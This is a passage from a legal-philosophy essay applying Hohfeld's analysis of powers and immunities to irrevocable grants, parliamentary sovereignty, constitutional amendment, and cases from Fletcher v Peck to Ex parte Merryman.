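4. So a grant confers lasting immunity against the grantor only under a rule that the grantor cannot change.

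"Lasting" means that the grantor cannot end the immunity. If she can end it but never does, the grantee may keep his liberty for just as long, but only because she chose not to take it away.

The first premise is true by definition, but a grantor may be able to end a grant without revoking it. Hohfeld notes that a buyer under an escrow might lose his "irrevocable" power if the seller sells the land to an innocent third person. If the seller can do this, the buyer is not fully immune against her, whatever the deed says about revocation.

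Influencing how someone else uses a legal power is different from having that power. Nascimento (2025), in *A Hohfeldian Conception of Normative Powers*, discusses an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A husband may be able to get his wife to give him all her property, but she has the legal power to give it away, because the law recognises her act as making the change. Similarly, the woman who sold her field might persuade the council to take it from the buyer by compulsory purchase. He would lose the field through the council's power, while remaining immune against her throughout. But that immunity would give him little practical protection if the council always did as she asked.

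The second premise fits the disagreement about options. If A takes B's money and writes "irrevocable until Friday", B gets a claim to damages under Langdell's rule and an immunity under the California court's, though A does the same thing in either case.

The seller of a field cannot revoke the sale because the rules for sales, unlike those for deathbed gifts, give him no power to do so. Giving away his whole title is not enough to make the sale irrevocable, since the dying uncle also gave away his title and could still take back the watch.

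A better objection is that a grantor needs a rule to have a power of revocation. On Nascimento's definition, a person has a normative power only if a system of rules, such as a legal system, recognises his act as the ground for a change. Often there is an express rule. The German Civil Code, which Hohfeld cites, allows someone who has given an agent a power to revoke it while their underlying relationship continues, unless that relationship implies otherwise. But suppose a club's rules let members give their parking spaces to each other and include no rule about taking them back. A member who receives a space may be immune because no rule allows the giver to reclaim it.

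The second premise should be corrected slightly: a grant leaves the grantor without a power to revoke only if the rules, by what they include or omit, have that result. The argument still holds, because a member who controlled the club's rules could add one that let him reclaim his space.

The third premise also needs the qualification that A can change the rule for grants he has already made. If he changed California's law of options only for options sold after the change, B's option would be unaffected. If a ban on retroactive laws stops him from changing the rule for earlier grants, B's protection depends on whether A can change the ban.

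A critic might instead say that the third premise concedes too much to A. If A can change the rule on Monday and revoke the option on Tuesday, he can end B's power by Tuesday, so B was never immune. This objection depends on whether someone has a power to do something if doing it takes him two steps. Hohfeld says that the person whose control over a change is paramount has the power to make it, which might favour the critic. But an attempt by A to revoke the option before changing the rule would have no effect, so it seems natural to call B immune until A changes the rule. The conclusion holds on either view, because A either gave B no immunity or gave him one that A can end.

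Most private grantors easily meet the condition that the grantor cannot change the rule behind the grant. A person selling a field or an option cannot rewrite property or contract law, which helps her make a grant that people will pay for. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for security in general, since a legislature might still change the rule. Grantors who make the law themselves are a harder case.

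### Governments as grantors

A government can meet the condition if somebody else controls the rule that protects the grant. Suppose an American state exempts a railway company from tax. Once the company has laid its track, the state has an obvious reason to repeal the exemption, and a legislature can ordinarily repeal its own statutes. But the United States Constitution, which no state can amend alone, forbids the states to impair the obligation of contracts. Hohfeld reports that litigants in disputes over changes to immunities relied on this clause and on the guarantee that nobody may lose property without due process of law. He quotes a Texas case in which Chief Justice Stayton said that a company's exemption could not "be taken away by legislation" and had the same guarantee as titles to land.

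Immunities of this kind burden other people. In *Morgan v. Louisiana* (1876), the United States Supreme Court held that a railway's tax exemption did not pass to the buyer at a foreclosure sale. Justice Field wrote that "the whole community is interested in retaining the power of taxation undiminished". If a company does not pay, other taxpayers may have to pay more, and voters who think the exemption was a bad bargain cannot elect a legislature to repeal it. This gives courts reason to hesitate before finding that a government has disabled itself, but it does not show that a government should never do so.

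If the constitution leaves a state with no power to repeal a company's tax exemption, a statute passed to repeal it does not change the company's legal position. The company still has no duty to pay the tax, and it need not prove that the state has wronged it or ask for compensation.

An immunity of this kind is easily confused with a right to compensation. In a famous article, Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed said that an entitlement is protected by a "liability rule" if someone who interferes with it need only pay its objectively determined value. Their examples included accident law, under which a careless driver compensates the person he injures, and eminent domain, under which the government can take property without the owner's consent if it pays for it. Hohfeld used "liability" in a different sense. In *Immunity Rules* (2022), the American law professor John Harrison uses Hohfeld's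 analysis to argue that liability rules are "a false category", because accident law and eminent domain are not alike in any important way.

Beswick (2016), in *Harvard Law School's Private Law Workshop*, summarises the reasoning from an earlier presentation of Harrison's paper. A negligent driver violates another person's right but has no power to remove it. As Harrison puts it, "committing a tort does not change primary duties or rights". A government that uses eminent domain does change them.

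Suppose a man carelessly drives through his neighbour's hedge and pays her £500. She still has a claim that he keep out of her garden, so he will wrong her again if he does it next week. If the government takes the garden for a road and pays her £500, its lorries may drive over it every day, and she may have to keep off. She had an immunity against the man but not against the government, because only the government had the power to end her claim.

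Harrison's distinction seems right, and it also helps with the ticket cases. On the majority's view in *Cowell*, the racecourse company ended the customer's liberty to stay, which is a kind of change a careless driver cannot make, and at most it owed him money for doing so.

An owner can nonetheless have a narrower immunity against the government, which protects her from losing her land without payment. She has this immunity if payment is a condition of the government's power to take the land, because the government then cannot take it without paying. If payment is only a duty that arises once the government has used its power, she loses the land and gets a claim for money, which is secure only if the government cannot cancel it.

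### Slow procedures and partial immunity

Many grantors can change the rules, but only slowly or in public. Suppose a town council has given residents a liberty to graze sheep on a common, and can end it only by publishing a proposal, waiting six months and then holding a vote. Until the council publishes a proposal, each resident is immune on any given day against losing this liberty within the next six months.

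This is a complete immunity for a limited time, and it can be worth a good deal. If grazing is worth £20 a week to a resident, he can count on about £520 of grazing after he learns of the council's plan. That may justify buying lambs to fatten over the summer, but it would not justify building a barn. The man halfway across the field in *Winter Garden* had the same kind of immunity, but only for long enough to leave.

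Publicity helps the residents in a different way, by letting them object to the proposal, find other grazing or vote for new councillors. But the council can listen to every objection and still end the grazing, so the right to be heard does not itself make anyone immune.

The waiting period protects the residents only if the council cannot dispense with it. If the council could abolish it by a single vote, it could end the grazing on the same evening. The protection also requires that a decision made without following the procedure be void. If such a decision is improper but valid, the residents lose their liberty and can only complain about how the council took it away.

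Hohfeld's innkeeper is another intermediate case. Any traveller who applies properly and offers enough money can impose a duty on the innkeeper to take him in, so the innkeeper has a liability to every traveller. He cannot end this liability just by telling a traveller he dislikes that he is withdrawing, but he can end it by going out of business. His position lies between those of a person who offers to sell land, who can revoke the offer by saying so, and a person who has sold an option, who cannot revoke it until it expires.

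The traveller is protected because the innkeeper must give up all his customers to be rid of one. This works well if the innkeeper has a grudge but his inn is full, not at all if the inn is losing money, and not much if he can close for a day and then reopen. Similarly, a rule that a grantor must revoke everybody's liberty or nobody's discourages the grantor from singling someone out, but offers no protection if the grantor is content to end the whole arrangement.

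### Immunity under a higher power

Almost every immunity in ordinary law can be changed by someone with a higher-order power, that is, a power over what powers other people have. A sceptic could say that B's option is not really secure if the legislature can abolish options, and that B has only exchanged dependence on A for dependence on the legislature.

This exchange can be a very good one. A stands to save $5,000 by revoking B's option on Whiteacre, while the legislature has no particular interest in the land and would have to change the law to interfere. Suppose again that there is a 40 per cent chance that A would revoke during the month if he could, and a one in 10,000 chance that the legislature will cancel existing options in that time. With an immunity against A, B's expected loss from revocation falls from $2,000 to 50 cents. B would be foolish to turn down the immunity just because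 it does not protect him against the legislature.

The calculation changes if the legislature wants Whiteacre, or if A controls the legislature. If A controls it, he has the same $5,000 incentive to end the option as before, and B's immunity only means that he must change the law first. That may still deter A if changing the law is slow, if he must do it openly, or if he would have to cancel options that he wants other people to keep buying. If he can change the law for B alone by signing a document, B has paid for an immunity that gives almost no protection.

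## Whether a supreme authority can disable itself

The seller of a field can make an irrevocable grant because somebody else makes the law of property, whereas a king or parliament with unlimited power to make law also makes the law that governs its own grants. Suppose Parliament gives a town the liberty to hold a market "for ever". By the four-step argument, the town has a lasting immunity against Parliament only if some rule that Parliament cannot change makes a repeal ineffective, and Parliament seems able to change any rule.

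### Hobbes on binding oneself

Hobbes, in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), concluded that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws of the state. His argument in chapter 26 runs like this:

1. The sovereign can make and repeal any law.
2. So if a law troubles him, he can repeal it whenever he pleases.
3. Whoever can be free when he pleases is free already.
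4. So the laws do not bind him.

Hobbes added that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". For example, a man who owes himself £10 can cancel the debt.

Step 3 looks false, but Hobbes doesn't need it here. Suppose a king bans everyone, including himself, from hunting in a forest in spring. If he hunts on Monday and repeals the ban on Tuesday, he still breached a duty on Monday, because having the power to end a duty is different from not having the duty. He might prefer to keep the ban, since repealing it would let other people shoot his deer. But the town with the market still has no lasting immunity if the king can repeal its charter whenever he pleases, whether or not he counts as "free already".

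The argument depends on step 2, which follows from step 1 only if the king keeps his power to repeal laws however he uses it. Suppose he enacts that nobody, himself included, can ever repeal the market charter or this enactment. If the enactment works, there is a law he cannot repeal, and step 2 is false. Hobbes would reply that the king can repeal the enactment like any other law, but this assumes what he needs to prove.

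The maxim that whoever can bind can release is true of a debt to oneself, because the debtor is also the creditor and creditors can waive debts. It does not show that an authority can release itself from a charter, because a charter has a grantee, who would be the natural person to ask for a release. Similarly, a woman who sells her field binds herself to the buyer and cannot release herself.

Hobbes accepted that ordinary grants bind the person who makes them. Curran (2010), in *Blinded by the Light of Hohfeld*, quotes chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, where a man who has granted away a right has a duty "not to make voyd that voluntary act of his own". Hobbes also seems to have thought that a monarch could give up power altogether, and on one reading that Curran discusses, his subjects then return to their natural liberty. On that reading, a monarch can do at least one thing that he cannot undo,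 and if he can give up all his power for good, there must be some special reason why he cannot give up a small part of it.

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes held that if a sovereign grants away an essential right of sovereignty, such as command of the army, without renouncing the sovereignty itself, the grant is void. His reason was that divided power leads to civil war. That might be a good reason for a country not to recognise some limits that its ruler places on himself, but it does not show that such limits are impossible, and it hardly applies to a market.

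### Two kinds of supreme power

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that the idea of an all-powerful parliament is ambiguous. A parliament with *continuing* power is free at every moment from all legal limits, including any it tried to impose on itself earlier. It can always repeal the market charter, so it can never give the town a lasting immunity. A parliament with *self-embracing* power can also limit itself permanently. It can make the charter irrevocable, but it then loses the power to repeal it. Hart compared the two parliaments to a God who has the same powers at every moment, and so cannot reduce them, and a God who can destroy his own omnipotence.

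Each idea is consistent on its own, but combining them produces a contradiction. *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, a chapter of Suber's 1990 book on constitutional amendment, quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who made this point in 1955. If this year's parliament has unlimited power over who can make which laws, it can take away the power of next year's parliament to close the market. So it cannot also be certain that every later parliament will have unlimited power over markets.

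Some parliament must therefore lack some power, but logic alone does not determine which. Hart thought this was a question of fact about the rule that a country's judges and other officials accept as the ultimate test of valid law. He thought British officials clearly accepted continuing power, though "no necessity of logic, still less of nature" required them to. He also suggested that self-embracing power might better deserve to be called sovereignty, because a parliament that has it can, at least once, bind its successors, which a continuing parliament can never do.

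Officials may agree on the main rule and still be unsure how far it extends. Hart imagined a statute that fixes a minimum wage for engineers forever and forbids its own repeal. Under the British rule, the ban on repeal would fail. But suppose Parliament instead provides that no bill about engineers' pay will become law without the Engineers' Union's confirmation, and that repealing this requirement also needs the union's confirmation. This would protect the engineers about as well as an effective ban on repeal, yet a lawyer could argue that Parliament has not limited its power and has only changed who must take part in legislating on this subject. The lawyer might add that, according to the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, Parliament could validly abolish itself. If so, perhaps it could transfer all its powers to the Manchester Corporation when it did so, and by the same reasoning transfer its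 power over engineers' pay to a new body made up of itself and the union.

Hart thought the steps in this argument were doubtful but not obviously mistaken. A court might one day have to choose, and its choice would settle the rule if other officials accepted it. The town would be better off if the court sided with the engineers, because a requirement that the town consent to any law about its market would then protect it from Parliament and still let the two agree on a change.

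Suber doubts that any legal authority can have self-embracing power. If law ultimately depends on what people accept, a limit that one generation regards as permanent may seem repealable to the next, and legislation cannot prevent this. He concludes that a supreme power to amend a constitution is always a continuing power.

His premise seems right, but his conclusion does not follow. Suppose Parliament makes the market charter irrevocable in 2030, and by 2080 the judges have come to believe that Parliament can repeal any statute. Parliament has its old power back, but it did not release itself, because the judges changed the rule. For fifty years the town was immune against Parliament, but never against a change of mind among the judges. A change in what judges accept could also take away a power that a parliament had always had.

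### Amending the amendment clause

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that an authority cannot use its powers to change the very rule that gives it those powers. If he was right, Hart's self-embracing parliament is impossible after all. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out a simplified version of the argument. Suppose that under a constitution's amendment clause an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it. The states want to lower the threshold to two-thirds, and three-quarters of them ratify a new clause to that effect. A lawyer might reason as follows:

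1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified the new clause.
3. So the new clause is valid, which means that an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the states ratify it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, since an amendment that 70 per cent of the states ratify is valid under one but not the other. No valid argument with consistent premises has a conclusion that contradicts one of them. Ross inferred that an amendment clause cannot authorise its own replacement. He thought that constitutions must rest on an unwritten higher rule requiring people to obey the authority named in the amendment clause until that authority names a successor.

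The obvious reply is that the two clauses apply at different times. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) defends a version of this reply and traces the puzzle to a simple form of logic that cannot represent time. With dates added, the first premise covers amendments made until the states replace the clause, and the conclusion covers those made afterward.

Suber anticipates this reply and thinks it fails. He argues that because the new clause gets its authority from the old one, the old clause has to appear as a premise, and the two propositions remain inconsistent even if the clauses are never in force together. But the propositions seem consistent once they include dates. Similarly, the woman owned her field on Monday and sold it that afternoon, so the buyer owned it on Tuesday. Without the dates, the argument goes from her owning the field to her not owning it, but nobody concludes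 that sales are impossible.

Ross would have a point about a clause meant to govern all amendments forever, whatever anyone did under it. There is little reason to read ordinary clauses that way, and American officials do not. Suber found that 47 states had amended their own amendment clauses and that no court had struck down any of the changes. He still thought the contradiction was real, but concluded that the law could tolerate it.

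Ross also objected that a clause is meaningless to the extent that it refers to itself, even if it refers to other things too, as Clark explains in *Self Amendment Paradox*. This would be a problem for the town, because its charter depends on an enactment that forbids its own repeal. Hart replied that a provision such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has a clear meaning because it does refer to other things. Hart was surely right, since people easily understand a sign that says "Do not remove any notice from this board", even though it applies to itself as well.

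### Who could revoke independence

Britain has given up power over large parts of the world, which makes it a good test of Hart's claim that whether a supreme authority can disable itself depends on what officials accept. Before 1931, a law made by the parliament of a Dominion, one of the self-governing countries of the British Empire such as Canada or South Africa, was void if it conflicted with a British statute that applied there. The Statute of Westminster 1931 removed this disability. Section 4 seemed to impose one on Britain, by providing that no later British Act would extend to a Dominion as part of its law unless the Act expressly declared that the Dominion had requested and consented to it.

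If Parliament has continuing power, it could have repealed section 4 a week after passing it. The Privy Council, the court in London that heard appeals from the Empire overseas, addressed this point in *British Coal Corporation v The King* (1935). Several companies convicted of crimes in Canada wanted to appeal to it. The Canadian Criminal Code barred such appeals, but the Privy Council had held an identical ban invalid in 1926. Viscount Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, decided that the Canadian Parliament had had the power to end these appeals since the Statute of Westminster. He added in passing that the British Parliament could still repeal or disregard section 4 "as a matter of abstract law", but that this was theory and had no relation to realities. On his view, Canada had no immunity against Britain under English law, though it had no practical reason to worry.

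South Africa's highest court took a different view in *Ndlwana v Hofmeyr* (1937), declaring that "Freedom once conferred cannot be revoked", as Hart records in a note. This is false as a general principle, since Wood's permission to attend the Doncaster races was revoked. But it had a good chance of being true of South African law, because the judges who declared it were among the people whose acceptance decides what that law is.

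The British and South African judges could both be right. Hart held that when a colony becomes independent in this way, there are "two independent legal systems", each with its own ultimate test of valid law. Suppose the British Parliament had passed an Act in 1938 to tax farms in the Transvaal. An English judge who followed Sankey would have treated the Act as valid. A South African judge who followed *Ndlwana* would have ignored it, and so presumably would the tax collectors in Pretoria. A Transvaal farmer's land would probably have been safe from the tax, but any money he kept in a London bank might not have been.

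The farmer's protection came from South African officials and did not protect him or anyone else from them. Ndlwana was a black voter in the Cape who had challenged a 1936 Act that moved black voters to a separate electoral roll. The court refused to question the Act because it regarded the South African Parliament as sovereign, like the British one. Ndlwana was more exposed to the South African state after it became immune against Britain.

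In 1952 the same court decided that the South African Parliament did have to follow the special procedure in the country's 1909 constitution for changing certain voting rights, which required a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. This briefly gave the voters whom the state classified as Coloured an immunity against losing those rights by an ordinary majority. The government then used its power to enlarge the Senate, filled the new seats with its supporters, and removed these voters from the common roll in 1956 with the two-thirds majority it had gained.

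Canada's independence took longer. Section 7 of the Statute of Westminster preserved Britain's power to amend the British North America Acts, Canada's constitution. The Canada Act 1982 provided that no later British Act would extend to Canada as part of its law, and Monahan and Shaw, in *The Canada Act 1982*, treat this as ending Westminster's authority to legislate for Canada. But Heard (1990) argues that Canada's independence has no single date, and quotes the Supreme Court of Canada as placing the acquisition of sovereignty sometime between 1919 and 1931. One would expect this if Canada's immunity depended on what Canadian officials gradually came to accept.

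In *Manuel v Attorney General* (1982), decided by the Court of Appeal, 124 Canadian chiefs sued for themselves and their Indian bands, asking the English courts to hold the Canada Act invalid. The old constitution had protected their rights to reservations, hunting and fishing. The new one recognised these rights too, but the chiefs worried about its amendment procedure, in which Britain would have no part. They argued that Parliament had limited its own power in 1931 and now needed Canada's real consent, including that of the Indian nations.

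The trial judge, Sir Robert Megarry, dismissed the claim. He held that English courts recognise Parliament as able to do anything except destroy its own omnipotence. This is the continuing power that Hart described. Parliament can release the courts of another country from their duty to obey it, but English courts will still accept whatever Parliament enacts.

The Court of Appeal upheld his decision without ruling on that point. It assumed for the sake of argument that Parliament could bind its successors by making future laws depend on somebody's consent. But section 4 required only a *declaration* that the Dominion had consented, and the preamble to the Canada Act contained one. So even if section 4 had limited Parliament's power, it would have given Canada very little protection, since Parliament could meet the condition by writing a sentence into its own Act.

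The chiefs wanted an immunity against changes made to their rights without their agreement, but the English courts did not recognise one. Canada itself now had an immunity against Britain under Canadian law, so for the Indian nations, the power to amend the constitution had passed entirely to institutions in Canada.

### Land, a college and a lottery

American courts have sometimes held that a legislature could not revoke its own grant, even when it had a strong reason to. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres, mostly in what are now Alabama and Mississippi, for $500,000, or less than one and a half cents an acre. The buyers had bribed nearly all the legislators who voted for the sale. Angry voters elected a new legislature, which declared the sale void in 1796, but the buyers had already resold some of the land. In *Fletcher v Peck* (1810), the United States Supreme Court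 held that Georgia could not take the land back from later purchasers who had not known about the bribes.

Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that one legislature can generally repeal the laws of another. But he regarded a grant as a contract that the grantor has already carried out, which includes an implied promise not to reclaim the thing granted. Because the Constitution bans state laws that impair contracts, Georgia had no power to revoke its grant. Without that ban, the implied promise might have left Georgia like the racecourse company in *Cowell*, with a duty not to revoke but the power to do so anyway.

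Marshall hinted that general principles might lead to the same result without the Constitution. Justice William Johnson relied entirely on those principles, and thought that the principle against revoking grants would bind even God. But Hart's God with continuing power could still revoke a grant. Johnson treated one of two equally possible arrangements as necessary, which is Hobbes's mistake in reverse.

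*Dartmouth College v Woodward* (1819) is better evidence of where the immunity came from. King George III granted the college its charter in 1769, and in 1816 the New Hampshire legislature rewrote it to enlarge the board of trustees and put the college under state-appointed overseers. Marshall held that the charter was a contract and that the new laws were void. He added that the British Parliament could have annulled the charter soon after the grant, and that nobody would have questioned its power to do so, though the betrayal would have been shocking. After independence, New Hampshire could have repealed the charter, subject only to its own constitution, until the federal Constitution came into force about twenty years after the grant. The charter's wording did not change in that time, and the college gained its immunity from the Constitution, which other people made later.

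New Hampshire had agreed to that rule, though, when it ratified the federal Constitution. An ordinary statute promising never to repeal the charter might not have bound the state, because the next legislature could have repealed the statute too. The state instead disabled itself by joining a union whose constitution it could not amend alone. This resembles Hart's suggestion that Parliament might transfer some of its power to a new body that includes Parliament and somebody else.

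The states soon found a way to avoid making irrevocable grants. Justice Joseph Story had pointed out in the *Dartmouth College* case that a legislature could reserve a power to change a charter when it granted one. New York's revised statutes of the late 1820s made every later corporate charter subject to alteration, suspension and repeal at the legislature's discretion, and other states adopted similar clauses. The Supreme Court could still hold a state to its contracts, but these contracts now gave the state a power to revoke. A company that took a New York charter in 1830 therefore never had the immunity that Dartmouth kept. A rule beyond the grantor's power to change protects only grantees who can get a grant without such a clause, and a legislature that alone issues charters has little reason to omit it.

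In *Stone v Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court went further and held that a state cannot give up certain powers. Mississippi had chartered a company in 1867 to run a lottery for 25 years, in return for $5,000 at the start, $1,000 a year and a small share of ticket sales. A new state constitution soon banned lotteries. Chief Justice Morrison Waite upheld the ban, reasoning that the people entrust a legislature with the power to protect public health and morals, and the legislature cannot bargain that power away. The company had only a licence that the state could withdraw at will, much like Wood's ticket to the races.

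So the Supreme Court in effect gave the states self-embracing power over some matters and continuing power over others. A state could bind itself by selling land or exempting a railway from tax, but not by licensing a lottery. It is hard to see why the line should fall exactly there. A permanent tax exemption might harm later generations more than a lottery that must close after 25 years, and Waite acknowledged that the tax decisions had met strong opposition. One defence of his line is that a legislature can roughly estimate the revenue it gives up, but cannot foresee which public dangers its successors will face. Either way, the Supreme Court rather than Mississippi decided how far the state could bind itself, and the Court could have held the state to its bargain.

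### Where a disability comes from

A grantor lacks the power to revoke when the people who decide what counts as valid law would give its revocation no effect. In *Ndlwana* they were judges of the grantee, the country that had received its independence. In the *Dartmouth College* case they sat in a federal court above both the college and the state. Britain and New Hampshire had each helped to put these judges in a position to decide, Britain by letting the Dominions run their own legal systems and New Hampshire by joining the union. In this sense a supreme authority can disable itself, but in doing so it stops being supreme, as New Hampshire did when it joined.

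Hart might object that a parliament could disable itself without any foreign or higher court. If British judges came to accept that Parliament has self-embracing power, they could refuse to apply a repeal of the market charter, and the town would have a real immunity. But the immunity would last only if the judges kept accepting that rule when Parliament wanted them to abandon it. If Parliament could replace them with judges who thought the charter repealable, it could end the immunity and recover its power, in much the same way as the South African government obtained its two-thirds majority.

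This suggests a limited defence of Hobbes. If a ruler appoints, instructs and dismisses everyone who decides what the law is, and his subjects have no courts of their own, he cannot give anyone a lasting immunity until he gives up control over some of those people. He can declare a grant irrevocable, and his judges may sincerely agree, but he can have the declaration reinterpreted whenever he likes by replacing any judge who refuses. He might also defy a limit that his judges still upheld, but his ability to get away with that would not be a legal power.

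## Legal immunity, moral immunity and the factual capacity to interfere

A ruler who defies his own judges may have no legal power to end a subject's liberty and still be able to lock the subject up. So "he cannot take it away" is ambiguous. It may mean that the ruler has no legal power to end the liberty, in which case the subject has a legal immunity, or that he has no moral power to end it, in which case the subject has a moral immunity. It may also mean that the ruler is unable to stop anybody from exercising the liberty. The subject may then have neither immunity and be safe only because the ruler is weak.

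Hohfeld distinguished an owner's legal power to sell land from her liberty to exercise that power. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z, but not the liberty. He also distinguished the legal power from the physical power to do the things that a sale requires. An owner stranded on an island with no pen still has the legal power to sell, but she cannot sign the deed. A forger who imitates her signature perfectly can sign it, but has no legal power to sell.

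The physical power in Hohfeld's example is the ability to perform an act that the law gives effect to. Interference takes a different ability. The owner of the field can revoke the walker's permission just by speaking, but to keep him out she needs a gate, a dog or someone to help her. Help from other people usually matters most. Nascimento borrows from Mario Stoppino the idea of "social power", the ability to determine how other people behave, whether by giving orders, imposing sanctions or showing disappointment. Presidents and kings rarely lock people up themselves, so their capacity to interfere is mostly social power over the people who do.

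Nascimento also extends Hohfeld's scheme from law to morality. If Ann has promised to help Ben move house, Ben can end her moral duty by telling her not to bother. He has a moral power over her duty, which a stranger lacks. A person has a moral immunity against a ruler if nothing the ruler says can end a particular moral liberty or claim that the person has.

Legal immunity, moral immunity and the factual capacity to interfere can each be present or absent regardless of the other two. One example in the table is the Edict of Nantes, which Henry IV of France issued in 1598 to allow Protestants to worship and his grandson Louis XIV revoked in 1685. The entries about worship assume that no king has a moral power to end people's liberty to worship, an assumption Bentham would have rejected.

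| Legal power to end the liberty? | Moral power to end it? | Able to stop its exercise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A farmer ends a camper's free permission, gives him time to pack, and has two grown sons to see him off. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The farmer lives alone, miles from any police, and the camper refuses to go. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Louis XIV bans Protestant services, and his troops break them up. |
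| Yes | No | No | A king with the same legal power bans silent prayer. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A woman lets her flat to her brother for a year. They agree aloud that he will leave if she falls ill, but the courts will enforce only the written lease. She falls ill, and she has a spare key. |
| No | Yes | No | Her brother has changed the locks. |
| No | No | Yes | The woman who sold her field comes back with armed friends and drives the buyer off. |
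| No | No | No | She has emigrated, and writes to tell the buyer that the sale is off. |

Only the third column settles whether the person will be able to carry on, but the first often influences the third. If the farmer can reach the police, they will probably help her because she has the legal power to end the permission. The same police would probably arrest the seller's armed friends. A legal immunity has most of its practical effect by changing whom other people will help.

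### Void acts

On the majority's view in *Cowell*, the racecourse company's revocation was wrongful but effective. By contrast, when someone lacks the power to make a change, the attempt is void. If a neighbour signs a deed giving the woman's field to his cousin, she still owns it, and strictly she does not need a court to cancel the deed.

She may soon need a court, though, if the cousin moves in. The land registry might also record him as the owner, and in some legal systems she could then lose the land. In *Frazer v Walker*, a New Zealand case that the Privy Council decided in 1967, a wife forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of their land. The lenders registered the mortgage and later sold the land to a buyer who knew nothing of the forgery. The husband lost the land. His wife had no power to mortgage his share, so he had an immunity against her forged signature, but he had none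 against the registration, because New Zealand law gave effect to what the registrar had entered.

Officials can often uphold an immunity by doing nothing. If a state tries to repeal a railway's irrevocable tax exemption, the immunity works as long as no official collects the tax and no court orders payment. This makes some immunities easier to uphold than claims, because nobody has to be made to act. But if a judge declares the order for a prisoner's arrest void, he can still be confined until somebody releases him.

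### The prisoner in Fort McHenry

At two in the morning on 25 May 1861, six weeks into the American Civil War, soldiers took John Merryman from his bed in Maryland and imprisoned him in Fort McHenry, near Baltimore. According to the Circuit Court for Maryland's *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify holding him. The fort's commander, General George Cadwalader, sent a colonel with a letter instead. In it, Cadwalader accused Merryman of treason and of serving as a lieutenant in an armed company hostile to the government. He also said that President Lincoln had authorised him to suspend the writ for the public safety, and asked for a postponement until he received instructions.

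Taney ordered a marshal to bring in Cadwalader for contempt. The marshal sent his card in at the outer gate, a messenger told him there was no answer, and he left. Taney said the marshal could lawfully have called on citizens to help him seize the general, but excused him because the other side was obviously stronger. Taney then wrote an opinion explaining why Merryman was entitled to go free, remarked that "a force too strong for me to overcome" had resisted his authority, and had a copy of the opinion sent to Lincoln.

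On Hohfeld's analysis, the writ of habeas corpus gives a prisoner the power, by applying properly, to have a judge impose a duty on his jailer. Suspending the writ ends this power. The Constitution permits suspension when the public safety requires it in a rebellion or invasion, but does not say who may suspend the writ. Taney held that only Congress could. If he was right, Merryman had a liability to Congress and an immunity against the president.

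Taney pointed out that the clause is in the article on Congress, not the one on the president. When Thomas Jefferson thought that Aaron Burr's conspiracy justified a suspension, he put the matter to Congress, and nobody in the debate suggested that he could have acted alone. In England only Parliament could suspend the writ, and Taney thought it incredible that Americans had given their president a power over personal liberty that the English denied their monarch. As a separate ground, he said that soldiers may not arrest and hold a civilian for an ordinary crime except to help the courts.

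Lincoln answered in his message to Congress on 4 July that the clause was plainly meant for emergencies. Its framers could not have intended the danger to run its course until Congress met, he said, especially when rebels might prevent it from meeting. Congress had not been sitting when the soldiers arrested Merryman. Lincoln's attorney general, Edward Bates, added that the branches of government were equals, and that a judge could not overrule the president's decision about how to put down a rebellion.

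Taney seems to have had the better argument about who may suspend the writ, although the clause's position in the Constitution is weaker evidence than he supposed. The Constitutional Convention first adopted the clause in the article on the courts, and a drafting committee later moved it. Lincoln's argument from necessity is strongest for the weeks before Congress could meet and does little to justify later suspensions. In 1863 Congress passed an act authorising him to suspend the writ, with wording that left open whether he had needed its permission.

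People also disagree about whether anyone disobeyed Taney. Yoo (2009) writes that the court ordered Merryman's release, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor has described Lincoln as one of two presidents who ignored a Supreme Court ruling. Tillman (2024), in *What Court (if any) Decided Ex parte Merryman?*, replies that Taney never ordered Merryman's release and that the decision was not the Supreme Court's. Emerging Civil War's *Ex parte Merryman Revisited* (2026) adds that Lincoln was not a party to the case, since Taney had addressed his order to Cadwalader.

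Tillman is right that Taney's opinion declares Merryman entitled to freedom without commanding anyone to free him. But Taney had already commanded Cadwalader to produce Merryman, and Cadwalader did not. In *Merryman Redux* (2019), Tillman suggests that it would have been blatant defiance for Lincoln to have the chief justice arrested for his opinion. That may be a fair use of the word, but the government did not need to go that far to keep Merryman in custody. Taney issued no further orders at least partly because he could not enforce the ones he had already given.

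Officials could also evade a writ of habeas corpus, which traditionally goes to the person who has custody of the prisoner. According to an Oxford University Press introduction to the case, the Lincoln administration moved prisoners from one jailer to another so that the judge's order would reach someone who no longer had them. An immunity can therefore fail to protect someone even when nobody openly refuses to respect it.

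The army held Merryman until July and then handed him over to the civil authorities. A grand jury indicted him for treason, but he never stood trial. Whether he had an immunity against the president's suspending the writ depends on whether Lincoln or Taney was right about the Constitution. Even if Taney was right, and Merryman had that immunity the whole time he was in the fort, it did not shorten his detention.

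### Is an unenforced immunity an immunity?

One might doubt that Merryman had a genuine immunity. In *A Debate over Rights* (1998), the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer distinguishes genuine legal claims from nominal ones. A legal claim is genuine only if it is enforceable. If a statute declares a claim but nobody can ever get officials to act on it, the claim is merely nominal. Kramer does not apply this test to moral claims. A man who breaks an unwitnessed promise to a dying friend still violates a genuine moral claim.

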